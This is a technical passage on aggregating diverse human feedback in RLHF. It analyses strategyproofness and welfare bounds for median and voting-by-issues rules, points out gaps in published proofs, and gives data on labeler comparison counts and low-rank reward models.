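A policy's expected features are an average over contexts, so the policies form a box only if the available options and their random mixtures form one in every context. If 20 features can vary between answers to a single prompt, the designer needs a possible answer at each of the box's 2²⁰ corners, about a million in total. The assumption is much easier to satisfy if only one feature can vary per prompt, because two answers per prompt are enough. Answers a and b from the first section, with features (0.8, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.7), do not form a box, because their mixtures lie on a line segment along which more caution always means less detail. A language model that cannot produce every combination of features also violates the assumption, and Kleine Buening and colleagues leave restricted policy classes to future work.

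The assumption also fails if each option has its own feature, as in the impossibility proof. A policy's features are then the probabilities it gives to the options. These add up to 1, so raising one lowers another, and the possible feature vectors form a simplex (a triangle for three options). The median rule here picks the option with the highest median reward, and labelers can manipulate it by exaggerating.

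| | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Labeler 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Labeler 3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Median | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Median if labeler 1 claims 1.0 for A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |

If everyone is honest, the designer picks B, which also has the highest average. By exaggerating, labeler 1 changes the choice to A and raises their own reward from 0.1 to 0.4.

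The table fixes the level of each labeler's rewards by giving option C the value 0. Another common convention makes each labeler's rewards sum to zero. The honest medians then become 0.23 for A, 0.07 for B and −0.40 for C, so the designer picks A even though no labeler has changed an answer. Comparisons cannot show which convention is right, and the convention can change which option has the highest median, though not which has the highest average welfare. With these features, Σ_i has no inverse, so the example also violates the paper's coverage assumption.

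### What estimation adds

Theorem 4.1 covers estimated rewards. It bounds what labeler i can gain by lying by a constant times

κ_i √((d + log(k/δ)) / n),

where κ_i is the uniform coverage coefficient of labeler i's data. After the step with known rewards, the proof supposes that the designer knows θ_i but has only confidence ellipsoids for the other labelers. With one feature, honesty is still exactly optimal. A known positive weight adds one positive number to the lower ends and one to the upper ends, and its size never affects whether their medians are positive.

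In the third step the designer also has to estimate θ_i, and labelers can now benefit from exaggerating. Suppose that, for the labelers with weights −5, 0.2 and 5, the designer's interval for the middle one is the true value ±0.3. The intervals for the other two are far from zero, so M is the middle labeler's interval.

| Middle labeler's report | M | Policy | Middle labeler's true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
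| 0.2 (honest) | −0.1 to 0.5 | z = 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.7 to 1.3 | z = 1 | 0.2 |

If this labeler reports honestly, the designer is unsure whether the labeler likes the feature at all. The false report removes that doubt, as in the earlier example with 20 comparisons.

The table ignores the randomness in the estimate. An interval of ±0.3 is about two standard errors after 180 comparisons between options that differ by 1. The designer picks z = 1 only when the estimate is above 0.3, which happens about a quarter of the time for an honest labeler with this much data. An honest labeler therefore gains 0.05 on average, and the lie gains about 0.15.

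Pessimism adds to this incentive. If the designer used the median of the plain MLEs, the honest middle labeler would get z = 1 about 91% of the time and z = −1 otherwise. That is worth 0.16 on average, so lying would gain only 0.04. Over all true weights for the middle labeler, the most the labeler can gain by lying is about 0.16 with pessimism and 0.05 without it. The pessimistic designer treats a weak preference as no preference until the data confirm it, so labelers with weak preferences have more reason to overstate them.

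### A gap in the proof

To bound the gain in the third step, the March 2025 version compares two policies. Let π° be the policy that the designer would choose if θ_i were known, and π̂ the one chosen from the honest labeler's data. The proof splits the difference in labeler i's reward between the two into several parts, and says that

min over θ in C_i of ⟨θ, z(π̂)⟩ ≥ min over θ in C_i of ⟨θ, z(π°)⟩

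holds "by definition" of π̂. That would be true if π̂ maximized labeler i's own pessimistic reward. But π̂ maximizes the pessimistic median over all labelers, which can be a different policy, so the inequality does not follow from the definition unless there is only one labeler.

With one feature, a direct argument gives the same conclusion. Suppose labeler i has a positive weight θ_i and the designer's interval for it has half-width r and contains the true value. If the whole interval is positive, it adds a positive number to both the lower and the upper ends. A known positive weight would do no more, so lying cannot help the labeler. Otherwise the lower end is at most zero, so the upper end, and therefore θ_i, is at most 2r. The upper end is still positive, so the uncertainty can turn z = 1 into z = 0 but never into z = −1. The labeler therefore loses at most θ_i, and so at most 2r, by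 being honest. For policies between −1 and 1, r equals the ellipsoid's radius f times κ_i, and the bound has the form stated in the theorem. The same argument works for a negative weight.

With two or more features, the problem arises in the second step of the proof, which relies on labelers being able to treat each feature separately. The box guarantees this for known rewards, but pessimism can link the features again because a confidence ellipsoid is usually tilted, meaning that errors in different weights are correlated. Suppose policies can have any detail and caution between −1 and 1, and the designer's estimates are as follows.

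| | Detail | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1 | 0.1 | −2 |
| Labeler 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Labeler 3 | 5 | 5 |

Both medians are labeler 2's. Suppose labeler 2 mostly compared answers that were both detailed and cautious with answers that were neither, so that Σ₂ has 1 on its diagonal and ½ elsewhere. Errors in the two estimated weights then tend to go in opposite directions, so labeler 2's data show the weight on detail plus half the weight on caution more precisely than the weight on detail alone. For a small radius f, the designer sets detail to 1, and a policy with caution z₂ has the worst value

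1 − f √((1 − z₂ + z₂²) / 0.75),

which is highest at z₂ = ½. The designer makes the answers fairly cautious although the median labeler is indifferent to caution, simply because labeler 2's data cover that combination better. Labeler 1 receives 0.1 − 1 = −0.9.

Now labeler 1 claims a weight of 3 on detail and stays honest about caution. The median for detail becomes labeler 1's weight, and its uncertainty is unrelated to labeler 2's weight on caution. The designer sets z₂ = 0, and labeler 1 receives 0.1. By overstating a liking for detail, labeler 1 has reduced caution and gained 1 over honest reporting.

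The radius f does not affect the best z₂ in either case, so the gain stays at 1 however small the ellipsoids are. Strategyproofness has to hold for every set of answers from the others, so this one set is enough to contradict the bound in Theorem 4.1. The gain remains even if labeler 1's coverage is perfect, because the tilt comes from labeler 2's data. If the designer knew all the weights exactly, the median for caution would be zero, a tie-breaking rule would decide, and the lie would change nothing. So the result with very good estimates can't be reliably inferred from the result with known rewards.

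A small change to the algorithm repairs this. If the designer builds a separate interval for every weight instead of one ellipsoid per labeler, M is a box and the features separate again. The one-feature argument then applies to each feature, and labeler i gains at most 2(r₁ + … + r_d), where r_j is the half-width of their interval for feature j. For large n,

r_j ≈ C √((Σ_i⁻¹)_jj · log(dk/δ) / n).

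The average of z(π)ᵀΣ_i⁻¹z(π) over the corners of [−1, 1]^d is the sum of the diagonal entries (Σ_i⁻¹)_jj, so κ_i² is at least that sum. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

gain ≤ 2C κ_i √(d · log(dk/δ) / n).

This is the rate in Theorem 4.1, apart from the logarithm. The gain can be larger when the intervals miss a true weight, but this happens with probability at most δ, and setting δ = 1/n makes its effect on the average gain negligible. Using the median of the plain MLEs also keeps the features separate, but loses the pessimistic welfare guarantee.

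### Which policies the data must cover

Kleine Buening and colleagues call it surprising that their incentive guarantee needs uniform coverage, although welfare guarantees usually don't. It needs this coverage because honest reporting has to be nearly optimal whatever the other labelers do. Their answers, which may be lies, can make labeler i decisive on any combination of features. The designer's uncertainty about labeler i matters most for those features, and nobody knows in advance which ones they will be.

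The paper also considers a weaker requirement, that honest reporting be an approximate equilibrium. This means each labeler does nearly as well as possible by being honest when everyone else is honest. The others' answers are then no longer arbitrary, and Remark A.5 replaces κ_i with the coverage coefficient of the policy that results when everybody reports honestly.

The proof, however, requires the coefficient of π°, the policy the designer would choose if θ_i were known. Suppose detail and caution run from 0 to 1, all three labelers like detail, and their weights on caution are −5, 0.5 and 5. The middle labeler has made 5,000 comparisons, 4,950 varying detail and only 50 varying caution, so the interval for that labeler's weight on caution is nearly ±0.6. The interval includes zero more often than not, so the designer usually picks the policy (1, 0).

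This policy has a coefficient of 1.01, which suggests a gain from lying of about 0.02, ignoring constants. If the labeler instead claims a weight of 5 on caution, the designer almost always picks (1, 1), and the average gain is about 0.3. With a known weight, the designer would have picked (1, 1), whose coefficient of 10.05 suggests a gain of about 0.2, which roughly matches the average gain. The equilibrium version therefore needs coverage of one policy per labeler, but honest reporting may seldom produce that policy.

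### The welfare guarantee

Theorem 4.2 concerns the loss in social welfare when all labelers are honest. With probability at least 1 − δ, it puts the loss at no more than

C √(d · log(k/δ) / k) + C · k √((d + log(k/δ)) / n) · max_i κ_i(π*),

where π* is the policy with the highest social welfare. The first term is the cost of using the median in place of the mean. The second is the cost of estimating the rewards, and perfect estimates remove it. It involves only the coverage of π*, because the designer is pessimistic.

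The second term grows with the number of labelers. To keep it the same when going from 10 labelers to 100, each labeler would have to make a hundred times as many comparisons. If we ignore constants and logarithms, set the coverage coefficient to 1 and give each labeler 1,000 comparisons, the whole bound is smallest with about six labelers. If all k labelers have identical rewards, the first term disappears, but the bound is still k times larger than for one labeler alone, even though pooling their comparisons would reduce the error.

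The factor k comes from the method of proof. Kleine Buening and colleagues replace the estimated parameters with the true ones, one labeler at a time, and add up the k changes in the median. But if no labeler's weight on a feature is off by more than r, the median is off by at most r, no matter how many labelers there are. Applying this to each feature separately removes the factor k. It also avoids another problem with tilted ellipsoids, which is that the change in the median may lie outside all of them. The drawback is that the bound then depends on how well the comparisons test each weight by itself, instead of on κ_i(π*).

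Proposition 4.3 extends the guarantee to labelers who lie in their own interest, provided that each has a report that is best whatever the others do. The proof relies on the claims that such labelers never reverse a preference and that exaggerating one "cannot worsen the suboptimality", because exaggeration only protects the sign of the preference from estimation error. The second claim holds when the median weight has the same sign as the mean, but it can fail when the signs differ. If the weights are −5, 0.2 and 4, the mean is −0.27 and the best policy is z = −1. With the same interval of ±0.3, honest reports lead to z = 0 and a loss of 0.27. If the middle labeler exaggerates, the policy becomes z = 1 and the loss doubles.

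Theorems 5.1 and 5.2 extend the incentive and welfare bounds to tasks with several steps, with nearly the same proofs. The box assumption is harder to meet in such tasks, because an action that changes one feature also affects which contexts come later. For example, a car that drives faster catches up with other cars more often, so a designer may be unable to set speed and distance independently.

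### More labelers do not bring the median to the mean

The first term of Theorem 4.2 shrinks as k grows. In the NeurIPS abstract, Kleine Buening and colleagues likewise state that the method converges to the optimal policy as the numbers of labelers and samples increase, and the only condition they name is policy coverage. But this convergence also requires the median of the labelers' weights to approach their mean, which doesn't happen in a skewed population.

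Suppose 60% of people have a weight of −0.1 on a feature and the other 40% have a weight of 1. The mean is 0.34, so z = 1 is the best policy and gives an average reward of 0.34. The median is −0.1, so the designer picks z = −1, the worst available policy, which gives −0.34. The loss is 0.68. The table shows the average loss when k labelers come from this population and the designer knows all their weights exactly.

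| Labelers | Chance that most have weight −0.1 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0 |
| 3 | 65% | 0.23 |
| 11 | 75% | 0.41 |
| 101 | 98% | 0.66 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0.68 |

The loss grows with the number of labelers, because a larger group reflects the skew in the population more reliably.

The March 2025 version derives the first term from a lemma about labelers whose weights are independent draws from a sub-Gaussian distribution, which roughly means that extreme weights are at least as rare as in a normal distribution. Any population with bounded weights qualifies, including this one. The proof uses the fact that the median can exceed the mean by t only if at least half the labelers exceed the mean by t. The proof also assumes that the chance p of a single labeler doing so is well below ½. This is right for large t, but the lemma's assumptions don't keep p below ½ for small t.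 The same problem arises for labelers below the mean, and in the example, 60% of labelers have weights 0.44 below it. The argument shows that the gap between the median and the mean is at most a fixed multiple of the population's spread, not that the gap closes.

The lemma would be correct if it assumed a distribution symmetric about its mean, such as a normal distribution. A weaker condition is enough for the policy, because it depends only on signs when the weights are known. If the population's mean and median have the same sign on every feature, the loss goes to zero as k grows. If they differ in sign on some feature, the designer eventually loses twice the size of the mean there. The mean and median are never more than one standard deviation apart, so this loss is at most two standard deviations per feature.

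No other strategyproof rule could avoid losses of this kind. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* shows that a method with known rewards is strategyproof exactly when each labeler receives their favorite outcome from a menu that depends only on the other labelers' reports. With one feature, the favorite is always the highest or lowest value on the menu, so the method can respond only to the sign of each labeler's weight.

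Suppose that in a second population, 60% have a weight of −1 and 40% have a weight of 0.1. The mean is −0.56, and the best policy is z = −1. The signs are the same as in the population above, so a strategyproof method has to choose the same average z for both. It loses 0.34(1 − z) in the first and 0.56(1 + z) in the second. The larger of the two losses is smallest at z ≈ −0.24, where both are 0.42. Every strategyproof method therefore loses at least 0.42 in one of these populations, even with perfect estimates and any number of labelers.

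## Rules that need only each labeler's side on each question

With known rewards, the median rule uses only the sign of each labeler's weight on each feature, and it requires the available policies to form a box. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, by Wojtowicz, Si, Doshi-Velez and Procaccia (2026), keeps a linear reward for each labeler but has labelers vote on whole questions instead of features, so the policies no longer need to form a box. The paper sets estimation aside, so each labeler reports a parameter θ_i, and this report may be false.

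### The impact of a model

Wojtowicz and colleagues consider a model that faces questions with two possible answers each. Let x be the feature difference between the first answer and the second. A model with parameter θ picks the first answer with probability σ(⟨θ, x⟩). It therefore draws its answers at random, as a Bradley–Terry labeler does, and does not always pick the answer with the higher reward. Compared with tossing a coin on every question, labeler i gains

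U_i(θ) = E[⟨θ_i, x⟩ · (σ(⟨θ, x⟩) − ½)],

where E averages over the questions the model meets. Since θ_i is the same for every question, it can move outside the average:

U_i(θ) = ⟨θ_i, ψ(θ)⟩, with ψ(θ) = E[x · (σ(⟨θ, x⟩) − ½)].

The model's impact, ψ, is the vector of its expected features minus those of a coin-tossing model. Using ψ measures every labeler's rewards relative to coin tossing, so the absolute level of those rewards, which comparisons cannot reveal, does not matter.

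Welfare is a complicated function of the parameter θ but a linear function of the impact ψ, so the designer can choose the best impact first and then look for a parameter that produces it. The possible impacts are the averages E[t·x], where t is a number between −½ and ½ chosen separately for each question. They form a convex set with flat sides. Theorem 1 in the paper shows that every impact inside this set comes from some parameter, while a model can only approach the impacts on its edge, with longer and longer parameters.

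### Voting on each question

In voting by issues, each labeler votes on every question for the answer that their reported θ_i favours, and the votes determine how often the model gives each answer. The designer may use a different voting rule for each question, but an extra vote for an answer must never make that answer less likely, and a unanimous vote must decide the question.

Every such rule is strategyproof when the designer knows the reported parameters exactly. A labeler's welfare is a sum over questions, and their report affects each question only through their vote. Voting for the answer they prefer is never worse than voting against it, and reporting the true θ_i casts that vote on every question. *The structure of strategy-proof social choice* (Nehring and Puppe, 2007) is one of the earlier economics papers on rules of this kind in other settings. The impossibility theorem for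 voting does not apply because each question has only two answers. It could apply if a model had to choose among three answers to one prompt.

The table uses the two feature differences from the earlier estimation example and assumes that both questions are equally common. It shows how much each labeler prefers the first answer.

| | Question 1, x = (0.3, −0.4) | Question 2, x = (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
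| Labeler 1, weights (2, −1) | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Labeler 2, weights (1, 2) | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Labeler 3, weights (−2, −1) | −0.2 | −1.5 |
| Total | 0.3 | 0.5 |

A welfare maximizer picks the first answer to both questions. Labeler 2 can prevent this by doubling their reported weights, which changes the total for question 1 to −0.2. Doubling the weights doesn't affect a majority vote, which picks the second answer to question 1 and the first answer to question 2, for an impact of (0.05, 0.225). Labeler 2 gains 0.5 compared with coin tossing, while labeler 1 loses 0.125 and labeler 3 loses 0.325. The total gain is 0.05, compared with 0.2 for the welfare maximizer, because the strength of labeler 1's preference doesn't affect the vote on question 1.

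Random dictatorship, which gives the answer preferred by a randomly drawn labeler, is also a form of voting by issues. Drawing a new labeler for each question gives the same average welfare as drawing one for all questions, and it makes an answer's probability equal to its share of the vote. If each labeler is equally likely to be drawn, the model in the example gives the first answer to question 1 a third of the time and the first answer to question 2 two thirds of the time. A single model with θ ≈ (−0.20, 1.58) produces these probabilities.

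With more questions than features, a single model may match the welfare of a vote without matching its answers. Suppose three equally common questions have the feature differences (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and the labelers' weights are (1, 1), (1, −2) and (−2, 1). Two of the three labelers prefer the first answer to each question. No linear reward can agree with all three majorities, because the feature differences add up to zero. For the same reason, following the majority has zero impact, so a model that tosses a coin on every question gives each labeler the same welfare as the vote. This match would fail if the third question became rarer, because following the majority would then produce a different average feature difference from tossing coins.

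### The price of ignoring strength

Suppose ten labelers answer one question. Nine prefer the second answer by 0.1, and one prefers the first by 1. The total reward favours the first answer by 0.1, but a random dictatorship picks it only 10% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. If the one labeler preferred the first answer by 100, each labeler would still be on the same side, so the model would behave the same way, but the loss would be almost a thousand times larger.

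Proposition 3 generalizes this. Whatever probabilities the designer gives the labelers, there are preferences for which a random dictatorship achieves an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible welfare, as long as the impacts vary in at least two dimensions and welfare counts more than one person. A second result limits the loss when people are similar. It is at most the average length of x times the average distance between the labelers' parameters and their mean. This limit can be far too high when people agree on every answer and differ only in how much they care, because a random dictatorship then loses nothing.

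*Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, 2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion under stronger assumptions. All features and weights are non-negative, each option's features and each voter's weights sum to 1, and every voter's weights are a mixture of the options' feature vectors. The best possible welfare is then at most a constant times d³ times the welfare of a random dictatorship, however many voters and options there are. The best rule that uses both the rankings and the options' features reduces d³ to √d, and the paper's best rule for rankings alone reduces it to d. The example with ten labelers can still occur, for instance when the options have features (1, 0) and (0, 1), one voter has weights (1, 0) and the other nine have (0.45, 0.55). But random dictatorship achieves 98% of the best possible welfare there, because welfare is now measured from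 zero reward instead of from coin tossing, and the nine voters get almost as much from one option as from the other. Nobody can prefer an answer by 100, since no reward exceeds 1. Whether it is fair to make everyone's weights sum to 1 depends on what the designer thinks a long θ_i means, and as the estimation section explained, it may only mean that the labeler answers carefully.

### The pooled fit as a randomly drawn labeler

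Under certain conditions, a pooled fit comes close to a random dictatorship. Let μ be the share of labels that favour the first answer to a question. At the maximum of the pooled likelihood, the slope is zero, so

E[x · (μ − σ(⟨θ̂, x⟩))] = 0.

If the training questions have the same distribution as the questions the model later receives, rearranging this equation gives ψ(θ̂) = E[x · (μ − ½)]. This is also the impact of drawing a labeler at random for each question and copying their answer (Proposition 4). The equation holds even if the labels don't follow any linear Bradley–Terry model. The fitted model can be wrong about the share on every question, as long as its errors cancel in the average.

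If labelers never contradict themselves, the randomly drawn labeler always gives their preferred answer. The pooled fit is then a strategyproof form of voting by issues, and it is a random dictatorship if every labeler is equally likely to answer each question (Corollary 1).

Evidence that labelers can manipulate RLHF rests on different assumptions, though it seems to conflict with this. One difference is noise in the labelers' choices. A labeler who prefers an answer by 0.25 picks it 56% of the time. By claiming a preference of 2.5, they would pick it 92% of the time, and in a pool of ten labelers the model would then give that answer about 3.6 percentage points more often. Corollary 3 shows that exaggerating more always helps the labeler more, so there is no best report. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*,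 expect the same behaviour on rating scales, where overreporting is the natural strategy.

The gain is small when there are many labelers. With k equally weighted labelers and unlimited data, a labeler who prefers an answer by D can gain at most D(1 − σ(D))/k on that question, which is never more than 0.28/k. With 1,000 labelers, this is less than 0.0003.

The other difference is that Wojtowicz and colleagues let the model draw its answers at random, whereas most of the theory uses the policy with the highest estimated reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite earlier work showing that standard RLHF implicitly uses the Borda count, a voting rule that labelers can manipulate. If every option has its own weight and labelers compare all pairs equally often, the pooled reward ranks the options by their total number of wins. Suppose five labelers almost never contradict themselves. Two rank four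 options as A, B, C, D, and three rank them as B, A, C, D. An option gets one win for each option a labeler ranks below it, so B has 13 wins and A has 12, and a reward-maximizing model picks B over A. If one of the first two labelers claims the ranking A, C, D, B, then B drops to 11 wins and the model picks A.

The lie works even though the labelers are consistent, because false votes about C and D change the estimated gap between A and B. After the lie, a model that samples its answers would also choose A over B more often, but it would choose B over C and D less often. By Proposition 4, the labeler would lose more from the second change than they gained from the first. Kleine Buening and colleagues' own examples concern methods that maximize welfare or protect the worst-off labeler, so they don't contradict Corollary 1 either.

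Corollary 4 bounds how far the pooled fit is from a random dictatorship when labelers are not perfectly consistent. All rewards are multiplied by η, so a larger η means more consistent answers, and m_i is labeler i's smallest reward gap between two answers to any question. The two impacts differ by at most the average length of x times the average of e^(−ηm_i) over labelers. With m_i = 1 and η = 5 for everyone, the second factor is below 1%. A single question on which every labeler is nearly indifferent makes the bound useless, but the proof shows that the actual difference depends on all the questions and may still be small.

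### Rankings that a linear reward can produce

This work builds on linear social choice, a framework from Ge, Halpern and colleagues' *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024). Each voter ranks a fixed set of options by a linear reward over known features, without noise. The designer must return a ranking that some linear reward could also produce. This restriction, which ordinary elections don't have, can rule out the majority's ranking even when the majority's preferences are consistent.

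Ge, Halpern and colleagues prove that a linear Bradley–Terry fit can violate two basic requirements. Pareto optimality requires ranking one option above another if every voter does. Pairwise majority consistency requires returning the majority's ranking whenever the pairwise majorities form a ranking that a linear reward can produce. A simplified version of their example has four options, a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1), c = (0, 0) and c′ = (−ε, ε/2), with ε tiny. Suppose 60% of voters have weights (1, 4) and 40% have (−1, 0). Every voter's reward is ε higher for c′ than for c, but the pooled fit has weights of about (0.20, 0.10) and so ranks c above c′. Most comparisons involve a or b, and the fit gets those approximately right at the expense of the pair on which all voters agree.

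The theorem covers most convex losses and holds even when every voter supplies a complete ranking, so more data would not help. But it does not show how much welfare is lost, and in this example the mistake lowers each voter's welfare by only ε. Voting by issues always picks c′ when the question is c or c′. A single model built to match the average welfare of that vote might not, because it can make up for the lost welfare on other questions.

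The same paper gives a rule that meets both requirements. It fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it takes the options that a linear reward can still place there without overruling a unanimous preference, and picks the one that wins the most majority contests. It also needs only each voter's side on each question. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a learning algorithm that handles partial preferences and majority cycles and violates the two requirements less often than the linear Bradley–Terry fit does.

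### Four datasets

Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted a separate linear reward to each person in four datasets. Participants chose which patient should receive a kidney, where a charity should send food, whom a vehicle should spare in a trolley problem (the Moral Machine dataset), and which of two language-model answers was better (the Community Alignment dataset). The Community Alignment dataset had 2,387 annotators with at least 20 responses each. The researchers used a text-embedding model to convert the language-model answers into vectors, then reduced the vectors to 15 interpretable features.

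The table shows how much less welfare a random dictatorship with equal probabilities produces than the welfare maximizer. The majority margin is the average gap between the shares of people on the larger and smaller sides of a question.

| Dataset | Features | Majority margin | Welfare loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 5 | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Community Alignment | 15 | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| Food distribution | 7 | 0.52 | 31.0% |
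| Moral Machine | 20 | 0.41 | 41.8% |

These losses are much smaller than the worst case in Proposition 3. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on the direction of each preference and differed in its strength. The losses are also probably larger than strategyproofness requires, because a random dictatorship follows the minority in proportion to its size. A majority vote is also strategyproof, and it loses nothing on questions where the majority and the average agree. The paper does not report the welfare of a majority vote.

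In the Community Alignment data, welfare maximization, the pooled fit and the random dictatorship each left some annotators worse off than coin tossing did. When the researchers maximized welfare subject to a minimum for every annotator, average welfare fell as they raised the minimum, and a small number of annotators accounted for most of the drop. The minimum gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it, so labelers may have a reason to appear worse off than they are, as under the max–min rule.

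Wojtowicz and colleagues caution that their guarantees hold only for a fixed feature map. If training changes the features, or the features omit something people care about, the guarantees apply only to the approximation. They chose 15 features for ease of explanation and don't claim that 15 are enough. When they added squared features, ignoring the added terms reduced welfare by at most 4%. They also assume that the designer knows, at least roughly, which questions the model will be asked, which may not be true in practice.

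### Learning sides and learning strengths

A designer who needs only each labeler's side on each question can ignore the length of θ_i. A labeler who never contradicts themselves has no finite maximum likelihood estimate, but their votes on the questions they answered are still clear. The temperature, the prior and the cap B on the length of θ_i affect how much a labeler counts in an average, but they don't affect the labeler's votes as long as they don't change the direction of the estimate.

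Suppose a labeler answers the same question repeatedly. The table compares how many answers the designer needs to identify the labeler's side with 95% probability and how many the designer needs to estimate the reward difference with a standard error of 0.1.

| Reward difference | Answers to find the side | Answers to measure the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2,200 |
| 1 | 11 | 510 |
| 0.1 | 1,100 | 400 |

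The stronger a labeler's preference, the easier it is to tell which side they are on and the harder it is to measure the size of that preference. When a labeler is nearly indifferent, their side is harder to determine than the difference between their rewards for the two options. For the same reason, Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik found that near-ties can make prediction inefficient. Getting the side of a near-tie wrong does that labeler little harm, but it can decide a close vote that matters a great deal to other people.

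The Moral Machine fits show the same contrast in real data. The linear rewards predicted 60.1% of held-out choices correctly, so they contained some information about sides. But their average log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes, was 1.005, worse than the 0.693 from predicting 50% for every choice. The fitted rewards therefore greatly overstated the strength of people's preferences. The 41.8% welfare loss in this dataset was calculated from the same rewards, so it is less certain than it appears.

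Estimating sides from noisy answers also gives labelers a reason to exaggerate again, because exaggerating makes the designer less likely to misread their side. If the designer decides each labeler's side by the majority of their n answers to a question, a labeler gains at most about 0.34/√n on that question by exaggerating, or 0.08 with 20 answers. This limit doesn't depend on the number of features or on the factor 1/γ. For questions the labeler has never answered, the designer has to infer the side from the fitted direction of θ_i, which requires the labeler's comparisons to cover the relevant feature difference.

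Maximizing welfare also requires knowing how strong each labeler's preference is. In the two-question example, the best answer to question 1 depends on whether labeler 1's preference of 1.0 outweighs the other two labelers' combined 0.7. With 100 answers to that question from each labeler, the standard error of the estimated difference would be about 0.37, which is larger than the difference of 0.3.

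## Sharing information across labelers who each answer little

Fitting each labeler's reward separately takes far more answers than real labelers give. Much of the work on multiple labelers therefore assumes a particular relationship among their rewards, so that one person's answers also help estimate the others' rewards.

### How many comparisons people make

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors write a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reported over 240,000 votes in their paper *Chatbot Arena*. Aiyer and Shao (2026) point out in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* that these votes came from 90,000 users, so the average user cast fewer than three.

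The number of votes per labeler had hardly changed by August 2024. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed a later release with 1,795,852 votes from 491,867 voter identifiers, or 3.7 each. More than a third of the votes were ties or "both are bad", which leaves about 2.3 per identifier that a plain Bradley–Terry fit can use. On pairs of models whose versions never changed, the most active 1% of identifiers cast 22% of the votes, about 70 each, and the rest averaged 2.5. The identifiers come from network addresses, so some probably mix several people.

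Paid participants do more labeling. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links every score to a pseudonymous rater, and its 1,500 participants scored 68,371 answers to 27,172 messages. Each comparison needs two answers to the same message, so using one answer per message as the baseline leaves 41,199 independent score differences, or about 27 per participant. Nearly half of these differences come from later turns of a conversation, where both answers were samples from the same model and may have differed little.

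| Data | Labelers | Comparisons per labeler |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, January 2024 | 90,000 | 2.7 |
| Chatbot Arena, August 2024 | 491,867 identifiers | 3.7, of which 2.3 decisive |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27 |
| Community Alignment, as fitted in the previous section | 2,387 | at least 20 |

With 1,000 features, a labeler's separate maximum likelihood estimate is unlikely to exist until they have made more than 2,000 comparisons, even if they pick at random. The Community Alignment fit used only 15 features, but a labeler with 20 responses still has fewer than two per feature. The convergence result of Kleine Buening and colleagues requires the number of comparisons per labeler to grow, so another million visitors with three votes each would not bring their method closer to the optimum.

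A designer could collect more answers from the same people over time, provided their preferences stay stable, and some evidence suggests they do. Kirk, Leqi and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, went back to 530 PRISM participants after two years, and 92% agreed that the description of desired AI behaviour they had written in 2023 still fitted them. Chen and colleagues found that Arena voters became harsher over time, calling both answers bad more often for the same pair of unchanged models. But when voters picked a winner, the stronger model won as often at the end of the 2024 data as at the start. Comparisons from different months therefore seem safer to combine than absolute verdicts, though a stable average could hide changes in individuals.

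### A few shared directions

The commonest assumption is that people differ in only a few ways. Each labeler's reward parameter is then

θ_i = U w_i,

where U is a matrix with d rows and r columns that all labelers share, and w_i is a vector of r numbers that belongs to labeler i. Each column of U is a direction of taste, such as liking detail and disliking caution, and w_i records how far the labeler leans in each direction. This is called a low-rank model, because the table of all labelers' weights has rank r.

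With d = 1,000 features and 1,000 labelers, separate rewards have a million unknown weights. Writing θ_i = U w_i with r = 10 reduces this to 20,000, with 10,000 in U and 10,000 in the personal vectors w_i. The number of free parameters is 100 lower, because multiplying U by any invertible 10 × 10 matrix and every w_i by its inverse leaves every θ_i unchanged.

| Labelers | Weights in separate rewards | Unknowns with ten shared directions | Unknowns per labeler |
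|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100,000 | 10,900 | 109 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 19,900 | 19.9 |
| 100,000 | 100,000,000 | 1,009,900 | 10.1 |

All labelers' answers help estimate U, but each new labeler adds ten unknowns that can be estimated only from that labeler's own answers. PRISM would have only about 41,000 comparisons for 24,900 unknowns. With even three shared directions, the January 2024 Arena data would have 273,000 unknowns and only 240,000 votes. If a labeler cast three votes, some w_i with three entries can usually fit them perfectly, which again makes the MLE infinite.

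The shared structure can replace missing data. Suppose everybody's weights on detail and caution are multiples of one direction, (2, −1), which the designer learns from one labeler's many comparisons varying both features. Another labeler has only compared answers that differ in detail, and their answers give a weight of 2 on detail. Their weight on caution must then be −1, whereas it would be unknown if each labeler's reward were estimated separately.

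In terms of coverage, a known U replaces the coefficient κ_i(π) with

√(z(π)ᵀU (UᵀΣ_iU)⁻¹ Uᵀz(π)).

For a policy with features (1, 1) and the labeler who compared only detail, the old coefficient is infinite and the new one is ½. The labeler's comparisons now have to cover r directions instead of d.

### What the joint fit guarantees

Zhong and colleagues prove error bounds for this model. They choose U and all the w_i together to make everybody's answers as probable as possible, build a confidence ellipsoid for each labeler, and then pick the policy with the best pessimistic welfare. With probability at least 1 − δ, every labeler's error satisfies

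‖θ̂_i − θ_i‖_Σ ≤ C √((r² + d r² log(d)/k + log(k/δ)) / n).

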